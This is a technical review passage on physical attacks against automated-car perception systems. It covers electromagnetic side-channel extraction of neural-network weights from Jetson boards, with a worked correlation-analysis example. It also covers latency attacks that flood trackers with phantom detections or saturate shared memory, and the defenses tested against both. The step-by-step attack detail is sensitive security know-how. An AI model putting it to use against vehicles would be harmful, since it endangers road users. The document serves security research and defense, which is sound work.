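Running the driving software on a separate computer isolates it from entertainment apps, but the car's owner can still remove the computer, hold a small antenna close to the chip and record its electromagnetic field while the network processes a series of pictures. The field depends on both the operations the chip performs and the numbers it handles, so with enough recordings an attacker can try to calculate the network's weights. Temperature and power readings taken through software are too coarse to reveal them.

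### Guessing one weight at a time

The method, correlation analysis, comes from attacks on encryption chips. Most image networks rely on convolution, which multiplies a small patch of the picture by a set of weights and adds up the products. The chip can't do this in one step, so it keeps a running sum:

z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

Here w(i) is a secret weight, x(i) the input it multiplies and z(i) the sum so far. When the new sum overwrites the old one, some bits flip between 0 and 1, and each flip uses a little energy. An attacker who knows the input and the sum so far can guess the weight, calculate how many bits would flip, and compare that number with the recorded signal.

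An example with invented numbers shows the procedure. The sum is 5, or 0101 in binary, and the attacker records the next step for five different inputs. If the weight is 2 and the input is 1, the new sum is 7, or 0111, and one bit flips. If the input is 3, the new sum is 11, or 1011, and three bits flip.

| Input | Recorded signal | Flips if the weight is 1 | Flips if the weight is 2 | Flips if the weight is 3 |
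|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation with the signal | | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The last row is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the predictions h rise and fall exactly with the signal s, and near 0 if the two are unrelated:

r = Σ (h − mean h)(s − mean s) / √[ Σ (h − mean h)² · Σ (s − mean s)² ]

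The attacker keeps 2, the guess with the highest correlation, calculates the new sum and moves on to the next weight. Once the attacker has all the weights in a layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs of the next layer. A real attack has far more candidates, about 35,000 for a 16-bit weight between −5 and 5. The chip also performs many other calculations at the same time, and their noise can hide the signal, so five recordings are far too few.

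### Recordings from NVIDIA's Jetson computers

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) was the first to recover weights from a graphics processor's emissions. It attacked two Jetson boards, the Nano and the newer Orin Nano, both running the image-recognition network EfficientNet-B0.

Their attacker must already know the network's architecture, perhaps from one of the attacks in the previous section. The attacker also needs a second computer of the same type, to run the same architecture with known weights and learn when each weight affects the signal. Another requirement is the order of the additions, which the researchers had to work out from the compiled program. The attacker must also open the target and know every input picture, or choose every picture if the network calculates with 8-bit integers.

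Horvath and colleagues report recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a model running on a Jetson Nano with 16-bit floating-point numbers. Some parameters required as many as 20 million recordings. Recording lasted ten days, aligning the signals took another day or two, and each weight then took six minutes to calculate. EfficientNet-B0 has several million weights, and one graphics card would need more than 11 years to calculate a million of them, though the work could be split among many cards. The researchers judged that they lacked the resources to copy the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have enough.

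Researchers recovered 316 weights from the first layer on the Orin Nano, using at most 3 million recordings. In the second layer, the chip adds four products at once, so an attacker has to guess four 8-bit weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations.

The network in these tests had random weights, so the result demonstrates that the hardware leaks rather than the theft of a working model.

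*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a second attack that needs far fewer recordings. It targets the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in modern networks. BarraCUDA predicted the energy use of a single thread, one of the many small calculations a graphics processor runs in parallel. Kraken adds up the predictions for all the threads in a group that use the same weight. It can also combine several moments in one recording, because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the picture.

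With these changes, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives the average number of recordings needed as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. In the best case, combining three signals identified a weight after just over 10,000 recordings. The attack still relied on choosing the inputs, and the researchers set most of them to zero so that only one weight at a time affected the result.

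| Attack | Target and number format | Recovered | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano, 16-bit floating point | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit integers | 316 weights in one layer | Up to 3 million |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit integers | 288 weights in one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |

Kraken also used an antenna to measure emissions from a desktop graphics card running a small language model. It reports that the emissions leaked information up to a metre away, through glass, and that a statistical test detected a change in the signal when a single weight changed. Detecting such a change is much easier than finding the weight's value, so this is not evidence that someone could copy a network from outside a parked car.

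Some computers run neural networks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the designer can rearrange. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that recovered the configuration of such a chip, meaning how many calculations it ran in parallel and whether it used 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. The sensor was a circuit on the same chip, so the attack needed no antenna. A single recording identified the configuration correctly more than 95 per cent of the time, and the average of four recordings always did. The attack had to distinguish only eight configurations of one small digit-recognition network, and it did not recover any weights. It is useful as a first step, because most attacks on weights assume that the attacker already knows the configuration.

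*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* reports that NNLeak extracted complete networks from an AI accelerator by correlating power measurements in several stages. Other researchers wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth from an edge device, which runs the network locally instead of in a data centre. Both statements can be true if the networks NNLeak extracted were small.

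### An attacker with a perfect signal

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with BarraCUDA, examines how far correlation analysis could get with perfect measurements. In its simulation, noise-free recordings give the exact number of flipped bits at every step. The attacker also knows the architecture, but must build on the weights recovered so far, including any mistakes.

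They compared three networks that sort small photographs into ten classes with AES, the most widely used encryption standard.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

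The comparison favors the attack on the networks, because the AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the network figures are for making a copy that classifies pictures as accurately as the original. Even 150,000 recordings were not enough to copy the small network exactly.

Depth appears to matter more than size, since the attempt on ResNet-18 failed even though it has nearly the same number of weights as VGG-11. Within VGG-11, the second layer took 500 recordings, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Computing time is also a limit. The attempt on ResNet-18 used about 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time, which would cost more than 5,000 US dollars to rent.

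### Rounding and lack of variety

Qaiss and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of neural networks that ciphers don't share. The first is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number has a fixed number of digits, so the gaps between representable values widen as the values grow, from about 0.001 between 1 and 2 to about 0.008 between 8 and 16.

Rounding can hide the difference between two candidate weights. If the running sum is 8, the input is 1, and the attacker has narrowed the weight down to 0.2000 or 0.2001, the chip rounds both 8.2000 and 8.2001 to 8.2031. The same bits flip either way, so even a noiseless signal can't separate the candidates with this input. For the second weight in a sum, this happens with about half of all inputs. The share approaches 100 per cent for later weights, because the running sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products. The attacker then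 needs many recordings to find the few inputs that separate the candidates. AES doesn't have this problem, because it works with exact bit patterns and spreads a change in one bit across many others.

The second cause is a lack of variety in the inputs to weights deep in the network. Correlation analysis compares how different inputs change the sum. A cipher's data look random throughout, whereas a classifier discards detail until only the class is left. Many networks also replace every negative value with zero between layers, so the input to a deep weight may be zero for almost every picture.

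The attacker can partly make up for this by using real photographs, which gave better results than random pixels in nearly every layer. Earlier studies had mostly used random pixels. It also helps to choose, for each weight, the position in the picture where its inputs vary most. Without this step, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 recordings. The attacker can't recover a weight whose input is always zero, but doesn't need that weight to copy the model.

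Realistic noise makes copying a network much harder. With mild noise, copying the small network took about 200,000 recordings instead of 5,000. With four times as much noise, 800,000 recordings were not enough. To estimate the noise in a real measurement, the researchers raised the noise in their simulation until the results matched BarraCUDA's. This level was more than 50 times the one at which 800,000 recordings were not enough.

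At that level and with 12.24 million recordings, the simulated attack found 86 per cent of the first layer's weights and 76 per cent of those tested in the second. This test followed BarraCUDA in using random weights and supplying the correct earlier values at each step. On a trained EfficientNet-B0, where the attacker had to rely on earlier guesses, the figures fell to 33.9 and 1.7 per cent.

These results apply only to the standard method, and other attacks might copy more of the model. The noise estimate comes from a single, older set of measurements. The simulation used one position in the picture for each weight, whereas Kraken got much better results by combining several. The simulation also covered only floating-point networks. Arithmetic with 8-bit integers avoids floating-point rounding, and Qaiss and colleagues leave open whether this makes a full copy easier.

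### From a copied model to an adversarial example

An attacker who wants to mislead a car doesn't need exact weights. To test whether an approximate copy would do, Qaiss and colleagues computed adversarial examples on a copy of their small network, using projected gradient descent with a budget of 5/255 per pixel, and tried them on the original. A copy made from 5,000 noise-free recordings worked as well as the original's weights, and better than a network trained from scratch on a public set of similar pictures.

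Rounding makes it harder to recover the weights exactly, but it also helps the attacker by removing small errors. If the attacker gets a weight wrong by the smallest possible amount, the error usually disappears within a few additions, because the chip rounds the right and wrong sums to the same number. In one test, more than 80 per cent of the sums were identical again after a few steps.

An attacker who recovers only part of a network can still use it by keeping the layers that were recovered accurately, replacing the rest with new ones and training those on their own images. The more layers the attacker had recovered, the less training data the copy needed and the better its adversarial examples transferred. This also worked for ResNet-18, which the researchers never copied in full. With realistic noise, though, the attacker would recover about a third of the first layer and almost nothing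 of the second, so the gain over an ordinary surrogate would probably be small.

None of these extraction studies attacked a driving network. The test of the surrogate used a classifier for tiny photographs and altered the pictures digitally. A car's detector is usually larger and has to find objects as well as name them, and the attacker has to print the pattern and put it on the road. Gupta and Passerone list recovering a network's parameters among the threats to automated cars, but their examples are embedded devices and a simulated chip. Aaryan and Zhou describe how software readings might narrow down the possible architectures before a probe recovers the weights, which might then allow a white-box attack on the stolen model. They present this sequence as a risk for suppliers, not as something anyone has done.

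Each step has some evidence behind it, but the evidence comes from different networks and conditions. The weakest step is recovering enough weights from real hardware. A stolen model also helps the last step more in some cases than in others, as the printed edge patches and the camouflaged car showed. Attackers targeting openpilot don't need to steal its model, because openpilot is open source and its network is available to anyone.

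A successful extraction may put more than one vehicle at risk. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, that an adversarial example made for one device should work on every other device with the same model. This matters to carmakers because an attacker who would not spend weeks in a laboratory to mislead one car might do so if the same sticker worked on a hundred thousand.

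### Masking, shuffling and swapping weights

Masking attacks the problem at its root, by making the numbers on the chip random. The chip splits a secret weight w into a random number a and the remainder w − a, multiplies each part by the input separately, and adds the results at the end:

a · x + (w − a) · x = w · x

Each run uses a new random number, so an attacker can't learn anything about w from either part alone. Multiplication and addition are easy to split this way, but replacing negative values with zero needs special circuits because neither part reveals whether the total is negative. Oesch and colleagues cite masked designs in which chip area multiplied by delay rose to between 4.7 and 5.4 times the original. A designer can choose a larger chip, a slower one or some of each.

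Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip performs the multiplications in a random order, so a given moment in the recording corresponds to a different weight each time. But researchers have recovered the random order from the recordings. Shuffling also suits chips that perform operations one at a time better than those that perform thousands at once.

*Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) examines MACPruning, a defense that randomly skips multiplications for pixels that matter little to the answer. Skipping them shifts the timing of the remaining multiplications and leaves the attacker unsure which products are in the sum. The researchers built their own version for a small network on a microcontroller and attacked 25 important weights with 50,000 recordings. Standard correlation analysis found three of the weights. However, the chip takes a slightly different time to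 handle an important pixel, an unimportant one and a skipped one, and each leaves a recognisable shape in the signal. After sorting the recordings by these shapes, the researchers found 24 of the 25 weights. They argue that rewriting the program to remove the visible branches would not be enough, because the choice of what to skip would still depend on importance.

Most of these defenses need new hardware or control over each operation, which a finished accelerator doesn't offer. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) describe a defense that needs neither, for Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running neural networks. They train several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same accuracy, and the program picks one version of each layer at random for each picture. With V versions of each of L layers, there are V^L possible networks, so the attacker's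 recordings no longer all come from the same weights.

| Protected network | Running time | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, first two layers, 3 versions each | 19.5 → 62.0 ms (3.17 times) | 1.04 times | 87.4 → 87.1% |
| Small photograph classifier, all layers, 2 versions each | 2.2 → 5.7 ms (2.58 times) | 2.06 times | 72.4 → 71.9% |

The protection reduces accuracy slightly but adds a considerable delay. The protected EfficientNet would be too slow to process 20 frames a second, because the chip can't branch to a single version and must calculate all of them, then multiply the unwanted results by zero. Chips that can branch should be faster.

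Kurian and colleagues did not try to steal the weights. They measured leakage with a standard statistical test, which compares recordings made with one fixed input and recordings made with random inputs:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √( σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r )

Here μ, σ² and N are the mean, variance and number of recordings in each group. A t above 4.5 counts as a leak. Swapping the weights increases the variance, which lowers t. In EfficientNet, the highest score fell by 71 per cent in the first layer and by 49 per cent in the second.

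In the formula, t grows with the square root of the number of recordings for a given difference in means. To regain the original score despite this protection, an attacker would need about 12 times as many recordings for the first layer and 4 times as many for the second. That is a real obstacle if the attack already took 20 million recordings, but a minor one if it took 10,000. For the same reason, a score below 4.5 is stronger evidence of protection when it comes from more recordings. In the researchers' most strongly protected network, a small one for reading digits, most of the second layer's scores fell below this threshold, but the test used only 20,000 recordings. The first layer still reached 42, which the researchers attribute to the inputs rather than the weights.

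Oesch and colleagues discuss another way to vary the weights, which needs no extra training. If a network replaces negative values with zero, a program can double all the weights leading into a neuron and halve those leading out of it without changing the answer. It can also reorder the neurons. A car could do this every time it starts. However, an attacker could still make many recordings before the next restart, and the weights would keep their signs. Rounding could also make the altered network differ slightly from the original.

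### Isolation and differences between cars

Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software can't read, even if an attacker controls the operating system. It can hold the key to an encrypted model and release the key only after checking that the rest of the software is genuine. This protects against malicious programs and against attackers who copy the storage. However, the chip still has to compute with the weights, and an antenna can pick up emissions from the protected area too.

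The protected area is also usually too small for a whole network. Some designs put only selected layers inside, which leaves the others exposed. Others, such as Slalom, send the heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator and check that the results are correct, but the accelerator still handles the weights in readable form. A car supplier that has paid for isolation may therefore have no protection against emissions. After learning of BarraCUDA, NVIDIA advised its customers to prevent physical access, which a carmaker can't do once it has sold the car. Shielding and added noise can weaken the signal, though an owner with enough time can remove a shield.

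Oesch and colleagues therefore suggest planning for the possibility that someone extracts a model. A manufacturer could install differently trained networks in different vehicles, so that a pattern made for one would be less likely to work on the next. It is unclear whether this would help, because adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks. The benefit would probably also shrink as an attacker opened more cars. The manufacturer would have to train, test and update every version.

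## Timing experiments: perception that answers too late

An attacker with a stolen or downloaded copy of the network can also use it for a latency attack, changing the image so that the software needs more computation to process it. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the output may stay the same, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may not detect the attack. Other software on the same computer can cause a similar delay without changing the image, by keeping the shared memory busy.

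### Steps that take longer on some pictures

In most detectors, the running time of the steps after the neural network depends on the scene, while the network itself takes about the same time for every picture because it performs the same calculations.

Non-maximum suppression removes duplicate boxes by comparing them in pairs. The maximum number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, from 4,950 for 100 boxes to 499,500 for 1,000. Each deleted box saves later comparisons, so the software reaches the maximum only if no two boxes overlap enough for it to delete one. An attacker therefore wants many small boxes that lie apart, each with a confidence score just high enough to pass the detector's threshold. Such boxes, called phantom detections, correspond to nothing on the road.

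The tracker compares every new detection with every existing track, so this part of its work grows with the number of tracks times the number of detections. It then looks for the best overall pairing, which in the worst case takes time proportional to the cube of the larger number. Phantoms also cost time after they disappear, because the tracker keeps their tracks through missed detections, often for 30 frames. If D phantoms appear in new places in every frame and the tracker keeps each lost track for R frames, it can accumulate about R·D tracks. Each frame then takes about

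R·D · D = R·D² comparisons

With 50 phantoms and 30 frames, that makes 75,000 comparisons per frame. A scene with ten tracked cars takes 100.

In a few detectors, the running time of the network itself varies. Pix2Seq writes its list of objects one item at a time, as a language model writes text, and stops when it produces an end marker. In *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered simulated camera pictures to make the end marker unlikely, which raised the detector's running time from about 0.1 to 3 seconds.

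### Phantom detections, from image files to parking lots

The first attacks of this kind on driving perception targeted duplicate removal. *Phantom Sponges* (2023) describes a single precomputed pattern that adds phantom detections to many different frames while preserving the real ones. *Overload* (2023) reports that one altered image took up to ten times as long as normal to process on an NVIDIA NX, a small embedded computer.

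Later tests cast doubt on these results. *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) tested the leading attacks on several kinds of hardware and in the compressed model formats that real products use. The attacks did not produce the delays originally reported and did not transfer to other models. The delays that did occur stayed within what the later stages of the driving software could tolerate, and all three defenses tested worked. The paper calls the attacks "just fantasy" in their current form, though it tested only attacks on duplicate removal.

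*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had meanwhile targeted the tracker. Detectors usually limit how many boxes they pass on, so an attacker can't flood the tracker in one frame. SlowTrack makes phantom objects appear in one part of the picture long enough to start tracks, then moves them to another part. It returns them to the first part shortly before the tracker would delete the tracks there, so the number of tracks keeps growing.

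On a desktop graphics card, a pipeline with a simple tracker called SORT took 1,082 milliseconds per frame under SlowTrack and 411 under Overload. The paper's slowdown factors imply about 21 milliseconds per frame without an attack. With three other trackers on the same card, SlowTrack caused delays of 0.6 to 4.1 seconds.

In a driving simulator, SlowTrack's delays led to crashes in 95 per cent of runs, and the car never crashed without an attack. The researchers had measured the delays separately and then added them to the simulated car's perception, so the runs show how such delays would affect the car, but not that the attack would cause those delays while the car was driving. The attack also altered pixels across the whole image, including the sky, which an attacker cannot physically repaint.

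For *SlowPerception*, a follow-up with the same lead authors, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) projected light onto walls and other surfaces in parking lots. They filmed the scenes from the viewpoint of a turning car and ran the videos through three trackers on three computers. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds and ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds. Tracking accounted for 99 per cent of it, while duplicate removal took about 2 milliseconds. This split fits the sceptical findings about the earlier attacks.

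SlowTrack did badly in the same test, even though its inventors had adapted it for the projector. With SORT on the same type of graphics card, it caused a delay of about 80 milliseconds instead of 1,082. It divides the available surface among several groups of phantoms, but a projector covers too little surface for that. SlowPerception uses the whole surface each time and varies the shape of the boxes so that new phantoms don't match old tracks.

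The attacker needs to know which detector the car uses. Patterns prepared on YOLOv5 alone had no noticeable effect on YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, which still processed each frame in 0.02 to 0.03 seconds. Patterns prepared on all three detectors delayed all three by seconds. The paper presents this as successful transfer, but every detector that slowed down had been used to prepare the patterns, and YOLOv3 stayed fast when the researchers left it out.

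In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues also used a projector, and their software adjusted the pattern to the scene about 29 times a second. They carried out 34 attacks on an automated car in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them during the day. A person drove the car, and the researchers later replayed its recordings on five computers.

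| Computer | Normal time per frame | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti (the car's own) | 0.06 s | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

The same attacks caused an average delay about 40 times as long on the slowest computer as on the fastest. Muller and colleagues use 0.1 seconds as the limit for safe driving. The two Jetsons exceeded it even without an attack, so a carmaker couldn't have used them for this software. The average delay on the two fastest cards was less than twice the limit. A delay of several seconds is therefore possible with real light on real surfaces, but its length depends as much on the computer as on the attack.

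### TrackFlood on a current embedded computer

Some newer detectors are trained to report each object once, so they don't need duplicate removal. They have a fixed number of slots for possible objects, and filling more slots doesn't slow the network. In *TrackFlood* (September 2026), Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues tested whether this protects the whole pipeline. They used YOLOv10 and YOLO26, which have 8,400 slots each, and RT-DETR, which has 300.

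Their attack tries to raise as many slots as possible above the confidence threshold, which was 0.25. A plain count of such slots is no use for computing a gradient, because it doesn't change until a slot crosses the threshold. The attack instead maximises a smooth substitute:

flood = Σ σ( 50 · (cᵢ − 0.25) )

Here cᵢ is the confidence of slot i, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A slot with a confidence of 0.05 counts as 0.00, 0.24 as 0.38, 0.26 as 0.62 and 0.90 as 1.00. The gradient is therefore largest for slots near the threshold, where a small increase in confidence adds a detection. A second term favors phantoms that are far apart, since the tracker might otherwise merge them into one track.

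The researchers used recorded drives to compute one fixed pattern for each detector and perturbation budget, then added each pattern to 593 frames they had not used to compute it. The detectors ran on the GPU of a Jetson AGX Orin and the trackers on its CPU. The deadline was 33 milliseconds, the time between frames at 30 frames a second.

Detector times stayed within 1 per cent of normal at every budget. The table shows the increase in median time for the detector and tracker combined, and the share of frames that missed the deadline.

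| Detector and tracker | Budget 8/255 | Budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, ByteTrack | 1.47 times, 0% missed | 6.90 times, 62% missed |
| YOLO26, ByteTrack | 1.18 times, 0% missed | 3.10 times, 0% missed |
| RT-DETR, ByteTrack | 1.09 times, 0% missed | 1.90 times, 26% missed |
| YOLOv10, OC-SORT | 2.11 times, 0% missed | 13.54 times, 100% missed |
| YOLOv10, BoT-SORT with motion compensation | 1.14 times, 12% missed | 3.30 times, 100% missed |

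The ByteTrack pipelines slowed down but met every deadline when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, a common limit for changes that people are unlikely to notice. Severe delays appeared at 32/255, about an eighth of the range.

At the smaller budget of 4/255, the attack slowed the pipeline with BoT-SORT by only 1 per cent, but the pipeline still missed 7 per cent of deadlines. BoT-SORT's motion compensation estimates the camera's own movement from the picture, which takes a long time with or without phantoms. Most of the 12 per cent miss rate is therefore due to the pipeline itself rather than the attack.

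The slowdown factor is a poor guide to missed deadlines. At 32/255, YOLO26 with ByteTrack took 3.1 times as long but missed no deadlines, because it had been very fast before the attack. RT-DETR with the same tracker took 1.9 times as long and missed a quarter of its deadlines. Even with the 13.5-fold slowdown, 99 per cent of frames took no more than 109 milliseconds, far less than the delays of several seconds in the projector tests. TrackFlood produced at most a few hundred detections per frame in these tests, whereas SlowPerception built up about 1,900 tracks.

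TrackFlood also assumes a strong attacker, who knows the detector's weights and can digitally alter the camera's images. Many of its phantoms were chairs, umbrellas and other objects that a driving system could discard before tracking. TrackFlood tested neither such a filter nor an attack limited to cars and people. It also ran the detector and tracker one after the other, whereas many systems start detecting objects in the next frame while the tracker is still busy. In those systems, slowing the tracker causes no frames to be lost until the tracker takes longer than the detector.

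### Limiting the work

The survey by Gu and colleagues distinguishes a limit on the work that enters a stage from a limit on the results that leave it. If a detector removes duplicates among 10,000 boxes and then passes the best 300 to the tracker, the limit caps the tracker's workload but doesn't shorten duplicate removal.

*TrackFlood* tests a limit that passes only the K most confident detections in each frame to the tracker. The slowdowns below are for ByteTrack at a budget of 8/255. The last column shows how many detections the limit let through without an attack.

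| Detector | Limit K | Slowdown under attack | Ordinary detections admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 1.08 times | 100% |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 1.06 times | 70% |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 1.01 times | 42% |
| YOLO26 | None | 1.17 times | 100% |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 1.10 times | 95% |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 1.03 times | 67% |

The limit removed nearly all of RT-DETR's 8 per cent slowdown only when it discarded 58 per cent of the model's ordinary detections. That would not be worthwhile at this budget, since the pipeline had met every deadline without the limit. It might be worthwhile at 32/255, but the researchers did not test it there. They also counted detections without checking what each one was, so the discarded ones may include false alarms as well as pedestrians.

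The limit controls how much work the tracker does, but it doesn't ensure that the tracker works on the right objects. An attacker who knows about the limit could make the detector assign higher confidence to phantoms than to real objects. The tracker would then finish on time but never receive the pedestrian, turning the latency attack into an integrity attack. Exempting pedestrians from the limit would give the attacker a reason to create phantom pedestrians.

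Another approach is to prevent phantoms. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses adversarial training to defend against latency attacks. It estimates how many candidate boxes the hardware can process in time and trains the detector to stay within that number. Filtering the image can also help. In tests of SlowPerception, blurring the image or passing it through a small clean-up network reduced the number of tracks from about 2,400 to about 500, but the attacker had not prepared for these filters.

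### Neighbours that saturate the memory

A neural network has to fetch its weights from memory for every frame. If other programs keep the memory busy, the network waits, even if it has a processor core to itself. *DeepPicar* (Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues, 2017) measured this delay on a toy car that steers with the same network design as an experimental NVIDIA car. On one core of a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap hobby computer, each pass through the control loop took 46 milliseconds. When programs on the other three cores wrote to memory continuously, each pass took up to 11.6 times as long, or more than half a second. When those programs only read from memory, it took at most 1.6 times as long.

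The network in this test was small, with about 250,000 weights, and the programs running alongside it did nothing but stress the memory. An ordinary music app would stress it much less. When the network ran alongside three more copies of itself instead, each copy was only 24 per cent slower.

Using a graphics processor does not remove the problem if it shares memory with the ordinary processor, as in NVIDIA's Jetson computers. On a Jetson TX2's graphics processor, the same network took up to 2.3 times as long when other programs were running, even though they did not use the graphics processor. In newer measurements by Que and colleagues, one unrelated program doubled the ratio of the slowest to the median frame processing time on a graphics processor. Newer hardware has more memory bandwidth, but these results are no reason to assume that it isolates programs from each other.

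Partitioning the cache did not help the toy car, because its network ran just as fast with a quarter of the cache as with all of it. When programs running alongside the network wrote to memory, partitioning made the worst slowdown even worse. Partitioning also leaves some information leaks open.

In *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, Bechtel and Yun (2020) explain how an attack program can block a shared cache even when it is partitioned. A cache has a small number of slots for tracking requests that are waiting for main memory. Partitioning divides the cache's storage but not these slots. If an attack program fills them, the whole cache stops accepting requests, including requests for data it already holds. The stoppage lasts longer if the attacker chooses requests that main memory must serve one at a time.

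The attack needed no special privileges and slowed another program by a factor of up to 111 on an Odroid-XU4, a small single-board computer. That program was an artificial test that mostly read from the cache, so the figure can't be used to estimate the slowdown of a driving network.

Limiting each program's memory traffic works better. MemGuard, a tool that Bechtel and colleagues tested on the toy car, limits how much memory traffic each core can use per millisecond and pauses any core that reaches its limit. The network needed about 400 megabytes a second to run at full speed, and restricting the other cores protected it. Programs on those cores run more slowly as a result, which is acceptable for a music app but less so for another safety function.

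A later study, *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore* (Bechtel and Yun, 2023), used software closer to a real product. It took up a challenge from the chip designer ARM, based on a display that projects warnings onto a car's windscreen. The display's positioning software estimates the car's position from camera images and had 50 milliseconds to process each frame on a Jetson Nano. The attack programs increased its position error by up to 4 metres, even though it had priority over them and its own part of the cache. When the researchers added the display's second task and loaded the whole computer, the positioning software dropped most frames and could not produce a path.

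The remedy, RT-Gang++, limits traffic to the shared cache and from the graphics processor, as well as to main memory. It restored the required speed and accuracy while the attack programs were still running. The recordings came from a small drone flying indoors, so the 4-metre error cannot be applied to a car on the road. However, the remedy worked on a complete application, not just on an artificial test.

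These experiments and the phantom attacks each tested one cause of delay, and Ma and colleagues made sure that no other program was running when they measured SlowPerception. In a car, both causes could occur together. If phantoms raised the tracker's time from 5 to 30 milliseconds and busy memory then doubled it, the tracker would take 60 milliseconds and miss a 33-millisecond deadline that it would have met with either cause alone.

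### How far the car travels in the meantime

At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels another 1.4 metres before it starts braking for every 100 milliseconds of extra delay. The table shows the extra distance for some of the delays above, after subtracting the normal running time.

| Measured case | Extra delay | Extra distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| TrackFlood at 32/255, YOLOv10 with OC-SORT, 99th percentile | 0.10 s | 1.3 m |
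| Projected light, RTX 3080, average (Muller and colleagues) | 0.16 s | 2.2 m |
| Neighbours writing to memory, Raspberry Pi 3 | 0.49 s | 6.8 m |
| SlowTrack, digital, with SORT | 1.06 s | 14.7 m |
| SlowPerception, projected, average | 2.4 s | 34 m |

Even the smallest of these distances can matter. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs 12.1 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour. If a delay adds 1.4 metres to a stop that would have ended just short of a pedestrian, the car reaches the pedestrian at √(2 · 8 · 1.4) ≈ 4.7 metres a second, or 17 kilometres an hour. With a delay of 0.87 seconds, the car reaches the pedestrian before it starts to brake. But if the software would normally have found the pedestrian at 40 metres, the car has 28 metres to spare and can still stop in time after a delay of 2 seconds.

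The simulations show this dependence on the situation. Muller and colleagues found collisions with delays of 0.27 seconds or more. Ma and colleagues simulated a car merging ahead and a stop sign, at 40 to 56 kilometres an hour. SlowPerception delayed the OC-SORT tracker by about 0.9 seconds, which led to a collision or a missed stop in 58 of 60 runs. The older attacks, which delayed it by 0.2 seconds or less, did so in 2 of 120. As with SlowTrack, the researchers measured the delay first and then added it to the simulation.

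These distances assume that only one frame is processed late. If every frame is late, the distance also depends on how the software handles waiting frames. If a frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds and takes 40 to process, software that processes every frame falls another 6.7 milliseconds behind each time, and is 0.6 seconds late after 90 frames. Software that skips to the newest frame avoids this build-up but processes fewer frames. If each frame takes a second to process and the tracker needs three detections to start a track, a pedestrian who steps into view will not have a track for about three seconds.

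Many phantom objects may also stop the car before it hits anything, because the planner tries to avoid them. Ma and colleagues therefore designed SlowPerception to keep most phantom tracks inside the tracker, which passed only about four to the planner on average. A carmaker can add a timer that slows the car when no new perception output arrives. This would prevent some collisions, but the attacker could then use the same phantoms to stop the car in traffic.

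### Slow cases and worst cases

Each delay in these experiments comes from a pattern that someone found, and another pattern might cause a longer delay. *TrackFlood* reports results for two patterns with the same 8/255 budget on the same frames. RT-DETR with ByteTrack took 1.09 times as long with the first pattern, which produced 37 detections per frame, and 1.22 times as long with the second, which produced 65. The survey by Gu and colleagues therefore reserves the term "worst case" for a maximum established by proof or by checking every possibility.

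The software's design sets an upper limit on the number of comparisons. RT-DETR can report at most 300 objects per frame. If the tracker keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, it could accumulate about 9,000 tracks and have to make 2.7 million comparisons per frame. The stronger of the two patterns produced about 65 detections and 29 active tracks, or roughly 1,900 comparisons. No one has shown that any picture can come close to the upper limit, but the experiments can't rule it out.

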